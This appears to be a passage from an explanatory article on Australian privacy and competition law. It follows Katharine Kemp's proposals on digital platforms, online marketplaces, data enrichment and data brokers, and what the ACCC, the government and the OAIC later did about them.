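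The prime minister and other ministers announced the government's response, Treasury's *Response to Digital Platforms Inquiry* (2019), on 12 December 2019. The government supported six of the 23 recommendations in full and ten in principle, noted five and rejected two. The two it rejected concerned copyright and tax deductions for journalism, neither of which Kemp had addressed.

The Australian government gave the ACCC A$26.9 million over four years for a digital platforms unit and agreed to raise privacy penalties. It also promised a binding online privacy code, according to text quoted by barnoldlaw (2019), a legal blog. For most other privacy changes, it planned further consultation and a review of the Privacy Act.

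Kemp and Nicholls credited the government for funding the ACCC unit but called the response a let-down. They objected that Australians already had weaker privacy rights than Europeans and Californians, and that the review offered only a possibility of improvement, more than 18 months away. The government had also put off decisions on unfair contract terms, unfair trading practices, merger law and search defaults.

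Communications Alliance had asked for a broad review before any changes. The OAIC had wanted a review too, but said the government could implement many of the privacy recommendations immediately. The government's timetable on privacy was therefore closer to what industry wanted.

### What became of the proposals

Progress was slower than even Kemp and Nicholls had feared. Parliament did not raise privacy penalties until late 2022. In August 2024 the think tank Per Capita wrote in its *Submission to the ACCC Digital Platforms Services Inquiry* that work on the inquiry's proposals had largely stalled. Parliament passed major privacy and merger laws later that year.

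The merger law went further than the ACCC's 2019 proposal by requiring large firms in any industry to give notice of mergers. It kept the "substantial lessening of competition" test, which Kemp and Nicholls had thought unsuitable for compulsory notice, but clarified that substantially lessening competition includes entrenching substantial market power.

The ban on unfair trading practices took longest. By 2026 a Bill had reached the Senate, and Treasury (2026) was consulting on extending its protections to small businesses and franchisees. The Australian Industry Group's *Unfair trading practices exposure draft* called the prohibition in an earlier draft too broad and uncertain, while the Justice and Equity Centre's *Submission from consumer advocates on Treasury's consultation on unfair trading practices* criticised that draft for having no general ban and too many exceptions. In May 2026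 the Consumer Policy Research Centre (2026) and other consumer groups nevertheless urged the Senate to pass the Bill as soon as possible.

| Proposal | What happened |
|---|---|
| Higher Privacy Act penalties | Law since December 2022. The maximum for a company is the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit it gained, or 30% of its adjusted turnover. |
| Penalties for unfair contract terms | In force since November 2023. |
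| Statutory action for serious invasions of privacy | In force since June 2025, for intentional or reckless invasions. |
| Individual right of action under the Privacy Act | The government agreed in principle in September 2023. Parliament's 2024 privacy amendments did not include it. |
| Wider definition of personal information | The government agreed in principle in September 2023. Parliament's 2024 privacy amendments did not include it. |
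| Advance notice of mergers | Compulsory since January 2026 for deals above set thresholds, in all industries. |
| Ban on unfair trading practices | Before the Senate in May 2026. |

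## What did Kemp ask the later inquiries to do about marketplaces and data brokers?

In her later submissions, Kemp concentrated on data that companies obtain about their customers from other companies. In 2021 she asked for a new rule to restrict the practice. A year later she argued that Australian law already prohibited much of it, but that nobody was enforcing the law.

### The marketplaces and the "anti-snooping" rule

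The privacy terms that Kemp compared in August 2021 differed much more in length than in substance. eBay's were 22,000 words long and Kogan's 1,500, according to Brookes in *Online retailers ‘race to the bottom’ on privacy*. eBay, Amazon, Catch and Kogan all reserved the right to obtain extra data about customers from other firms, such as data brokers, advertising companies and shops the customer had used before. A marketplace could add this data to its own records to build a more detailed profile, a practice the industry calls data enrichment.

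Customers could not refuse, and switching to another of the four marketplaces would not have helped. Amazon and eBay let people opt out of seeing targeted advertisements, but eBay's cookie notice warned that it might still collect their data.

In The Conversation, Kemp proposed an "anti-snooping" rule that would stop an online retailer from collecting data about a customer from another company unless the customer had clearly and actively asked it to. For example, the customer might tick a box reading "Please obtain information about my interests, needs, behaviours and/or characteristics from the following", above a list of named companies. Kemp would have allowed exceptions for purposes such as detecting fraud, verifying addresses and checking credit, provided the retailer did not reuse the data for marketing.

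Kemp gave the example of someone who orders a hedge cutter from Bunnings, a hardware chain. A link at the foot of the Bunnings website led to a privacy policy, which said deep in its text that Bunnings could share customers' data with "related companies". Retailers that receive such data often claim that the customer implicitly consented to the sharing. Kemp wanted to get rid of these terms, but thought that in the meantime it would be simpler to stop retailers from collecting the data.

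The rule would be fairly easy to check, since it depends on whether the retailer has a customer's request. It would not limit what a marketplace learns from its own customers, although Kemp separately asked for tracking and cookies to be off by default.

The ACCC's marketplace report of April 2022 agreed with much of her analysis. It found that the major marketplaces' practices were so similar that consumers had "little effective choice in the amount of data they share". It also criticised bundled consents. Kemp noted that some of the marketplaces did obtain data from brokers or advertisers, which her own comparison could not show because it covered only what the companies' terms allowed.

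The ACCC also found that marketplaces benefited shoppers and sellers, and that none was dominant in Australia. The second finding fits Kemp's view that competition on privacy can fail even when no firm is dominant. The ACCC wanted consumers to have more information and control, and supported banning certain unfair trading practices and making unfair contract terms illegal. These measures were much less specific than Kemp's rule.

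### Is data enrichment already illegal?

New laws were likely to take a long time, so Kemp also looked at existing ones. Writing about the ACCC's report in The Conversation, she asked why marketplaces could not simply ask customers about their interests and demographics. She developed the point in a paper that September, *Australia's Forgotten Privacy Principle*. Her argument, which she also set out in an article for the consumer group CHOICE, goes roughly as follows:

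1. APP 3.6(b), which she calls the direct collection rule, covers most companies with annual revenue above A$3 million, as well as smaller data businesses. They "must collect personal information about an individual only from the individual" unless that is unreasonable or impracticable.
2. A retailer follows the rule when a customer fills in its form, answers its survey or buys something from it. It does not when it buys the customer's age or income from a broker, or swaps customer records with another company.
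3. Buying or swapping data is therefore lawful only if the exception applies. The OAIC's examples of the exception are narrow, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing or finding a new address for a legal document. A retailer can ask customers about themselves, and they could answer most of the questions in minutes. Many would probably refuse, but this does not make it impracticable to ask.
4. Inconvenience or some extra cost is not enough, according to the OAIC's guidance. The burden must be excessive. Kemp adds that if a company has so little contact with people that asking them would cost too much, it may be unreasonable for it to collect the information at all.
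5. Consent alone does not make the collection lawful. The rule has an exception for consent, but only for government agencies.
6. Replacing a name with a hashed email does not avoid the rule, because the retailer can still link the data to a customer in its own database.

Kemp concluded that common forms of data enrichment are already unlawful. Kemp's paper did not accuse particular companies of breaking the law. It was mainly about the companies that buy the data, as Buckingham-Jones (2022) explained in *The 'forgotten' privacy principle that could derail Australia's data enrichment industry*. In their 2023 submission, Kemp and Greenleaf applied the same privacy principle to brokers, because brokers also collect most of their information from someone other than the person it is about.

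The fifth step seems very strong, since Parliament gave agencies, but not companies, an exception for consent. The third is less certain because "unreasonable" is a flexible word, and the OAIC's guidance includes people's expectations as a factor. A company might argue that customers who agreed to a clear data-sharing term expected it to obtain their data. But Kemp has survey evidence that 83% of Australians thought it unfair for a company to collect information about them from other companies.

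In *Why we need to enforce existing laws against ‘data enrichment’*, Kemp acknowledged that consent can still be relevant to whether direct collection is reasonable. One of her examples is a client who asks a lawyer to get financial records from an accountant. By this reasoning, collecting data that customers had requested under her anti-snooping rule might well be lawful under the existing rule too.

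### Objections, and the regulator's view

In January 2022 the data broker Experian asked the government to remove APP 3.6 "altogether", calling it outdated. It argued that the rule favours large companies, which can pool data across their corporate groups, over companies that have to buy it. Experian has a point, since the Privacy Act generally lets related companies share information that is not sensitive. Kemp (2022), in *This law makes it illegal for companies to collect third-party data*, replied that extensive collection by large platforms was a reason to strengthen privacy law, not to let everyone else do the same. But enforcing only APP 3.6 could still give large groups an advantage.

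Kemp also anticipated the objection that customers would tire of constant requests for information. She compared avoiding those requests to picking someone's pocket to save them the trouble of getting out their wallet. Informatica, whose marketing she had quoted, told Buckingham-Jones that its software did not provide personal information about individuals and that the product page was obsolete.

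None of these objections includes a different reading of "unreasonable or impracticable". Experian's request suggests, if anything, that it saw the rule as a real obstacle.

When Kemp published her paper, no court had considered APP 3.6. The OAIC had published one determination on it, about a military investigation of a former soldier who was selling items online. In May 2026 the OAIC adopted a position close to Kemp's in its updated guidance. *Chapter 3 APP 3 collection of solicited personal information* gives the example of an organisation that gets data from brokers for enrichment because asking people directly is inconvenient. That organisation cannot rely on the exception in APP 3.6 and must collect the information from the people themselves.

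This makes Kemp's reading considerably more credible, but it does not settle the law. The guidance is not binding, as the law firm Mallesons' *Out with the old, in with the new technology* (2026) points out. A company could still argue that asking its customers would be an excessive burden, not just an inconvenience.

### The 2023 submission on data brokers

Kemp and Greenleaf noted that data brokers sell to businesses, while much of the harm falls on the people the data describes, which economists call a negative externality. These people are not the brokers' customers, and it would be artificial to call them suppliers when they do not know what information a broker has. More competition could therefore increase the harm, for instance if brokers competed to sell more intrusive profiles.

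Kemp and Greenleaf argued that greater transparency would not be enough either, comparing it to improving the lives of caged chickens by explaining egg production to them. In her earlier argument about concealed data practices, Kemp said people might leave a search engine or social network if they could see how it treated their data. But people cannot leave a broker they have never dealt with. They could in principle avoid retailers that use brokers, though Kemp's marketplace comparison suggests this would be difficult.

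Kemp and Greenleaf thought the ACCC could make bad recommendations because it had decided not to examine privacy law. If it found that some firms lacked data they needed to compete, it might propose making data easier to obtain without considering whether privacy law was protecting the people the data was about. They also argued that a data enrichment service is a poor product if a business breaks the law by buying it.

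They wanted the ACCC to examine whether brokers' claims that their services were "privacy safe", or that their data was "de-identified", were misleading under the Australian Consumer Law. Anna Johnston, who runs the consultancy Salinger Privacy, gave an example in *Submission re ACCC Data Brokers Issues Paper* (2023). The broker SMRTR had said on Facebook that its data on 16 million Australians was "aggregated to protect privacy", but said on its website that all its data was directly connected to audiences through their addresses, emails, phones and other identifiers.

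Marketers often point to "data clean rooms", in which companies match their customer records under strict limits on who can see what. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, an industry group, promotes them as a technology that preserves privacy, while Johnston called them a way of laundering data. Kemp objects to companies profiling and targeting their customers, and a clean room can help both companies do this even if it stops one from seeing the other's customer list.

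The ACCC had also asked how to educate consumers and empower them in their dealings with brokers. Kemp and Greenleaf replied that people generally have no such dealings, because they do not know which brokers hold their data. Even if brokers disclosed everything, their practices could still be unfair.

A committee of the Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, took a much more favourable view of the industry. In the Council's *Digital Platform Services Inquiry 8, March 2024 report on data brokers* (2023), the committee said that brokers help smaller businesses compete with platforms that have plenty of their own data. It added that many services use public or anonymised data, and that stricter rules for brokers than for platforms could entrench the platforms. It favoured transparency and "real and meaningful choice" about consent for both brokers and platforms.

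The committee also criticised the ACCC's evidence that consumers were unaware of data brokers or unhappy with them. The ACCC had relied partly on an article by an academic in Milan, which cited no Australian survey, and on a survey of 1,000 people that did not ask about anonymised data.

### The 2024 survey and the fair and reasonable test

Some better evidence on awareness came in February 2024, when UNSW and the Consumer Policy Research Centre published a survey by Kemp, Gupta and Campbell in *Singled out* (2024). The researchers asked Australians how much control they felt they had over their data, whether they understood common terms in privacy policies, and which uses of their data they found acceptable.

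More than 70% of respondents felt they had very little or no control over what online businesses shared with other companies. Only a third felt they had at least moderate control over whether businesses used their information to profile them. Most did not understand terms such as "hashed email address" and "advertising ID", an identifier usually assigned to a person's device. Most also either did not know that such data could single them out or thought it unlikely.

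The results on understanding seem more informative than those on attitudes, because they don't depend on how much people would give up for privacy. They are also a problem for the Law Council committee's preferred remedy, since people can hardly give meaningful consent to terms they don't understand. Clearer language might help, but Kemp expects companies to keep inventing new terms. She also thinks it is unreasonable to expect consumers to master such a complicated system, and pointless to educate people who have no real choice.

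Kemp therefore called in The Conversation for a fair and reasonable test, under which companies would have to handle data fairly whether or not people had consented. This goes further than her anti-snooping rule, which relied on customers to decide. The test would protect people who never read privacy terms, but it would be less predictable, since regulators and courts would have to work out what counts as fair.

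### The ACCC's report on data brokers

The ACCC's data broker report, *Digital Platform Services Inquiry Interim Report No. 8*, released in May 2024, found that many consumers did not know how much data firms collected about them or how firms used it. Reading every privacy policy they encountered would take consumers nearly 46 hours a month. The report noted that firms could use de-identified data to target individuals without knowing who they were.

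The ACCC thought the risk of harm depended heavily on the product. It saw little wrong with using a list of dog owners to advertise cheap pet food, but warned that a list of "frequent gamblers" could help companies advertise gambling to people with an addiction. It also recognised that businesses use these services to confirm identities and prevent fraud.

The ACCC recommended dealing with the privacy problems mainly through stronger privacy law and more resources for the OAIC. It supported the fair and reasonable test, a right to erasure and a clearer definition of personal information, and suggested that a public registry of data firms could complement them.

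Kemp welcomed the report as the first in-depth study of brokers' consumer data practices by an Australian regulator, ten years after a similar American study. But she wrote in *Worried your address, birth date or health data is being sold* that there was no reported case of the OAIC enforcing the direct collection rule against a broker or its customers. She wanted the OAIC to enforce the rule and issue specific guidance on it.

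Salinger Privacy was more critical. It had told the ACCC about "Justine", a woman over 70 who received unsolicited marketing about a health condition. The three companies that had handled her data reportedly said she had provided it, and agreed to direct marketing, when she entered an online competition in 2019. The ACCC mentioned the case, then discussed confusing terms and conditions.

Justine said she had never entered a competition, and according to Salinger Privacy, none of the companies could produce an entry form. SMRTR's file on her included a work email address she had stopped using well before 2019. The file also had a code for whether she had supplied the data herself, which was set to "no".

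This is one side's account of a single complaint, but if it is accurate, clearer terms would not have helped. Salinger Privacy objected that the ACCC had recommended new laws without addressing whether companies were breaking the current ones. The ACCC had some reason to leave that question to the OAIC, since it does not enforce the Privacy Act, but new privacy laws will do little if no one enforces them.

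The OAIC offered Justine conciliation with one of the brokers. She chose instead to have the OAIC close her complaint and refer the matter to its investigations team, so she lost the right to hear what happened next. The OAIC's *Privacy Folder*, a set of briefings from November 2025, has sections on tracking pixels and facial recognition but no separate one on data brokers.

### What regulators have done since

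In its June 2025 report, the ACCC was still seeking a ban on unfair trading practices, and such a ban might cover some unfair uses of data. The OAIC has acted against several practices similar to those Kemp criticised.

In November 2024 the Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, ordered two companies to stop unfairly collecting people's information from third parties and to destroy their lists of sales leads. She said a fair and reasonable test would cover many of the practices in the case, according to the OAIC's *Grubisa companies interfered with Australians’ privacy by scraping data*.

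The OAIC also found against the telehealth company Medmate and the fertility company Monash IVF over tracking pixels, pieces of code that send data about a website's visitors to another company. It decided that people can be "reasonably identifiable" if a company can single them out in a way that affects their rights or interests, according to the law firm Gadens' *OAIC sweep highlights ad tech privacy risks*. Kemp had argued for much the same interpretation in her ad tech submission.

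In April 2026 the OAIC found that the company behind 2Apply, a rental application platform, had collected unnecessary information and had collected it unfairly. The OAIC's *RentTech platforms must stop unfair and excessive personal information collection* notes the imbalance of power between renters and landlords. The Administrative Review Tribunal is reviewing the decision. The OAIC can now also issue infringement and compliance notices, and it first used these powers in December 2026 (OAIC, 2026).

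None of these five determinations concerned a broker selling data enrichment. The 2Apply decision relied on the rules about necessary and fair collection, not on the direct collection rule.
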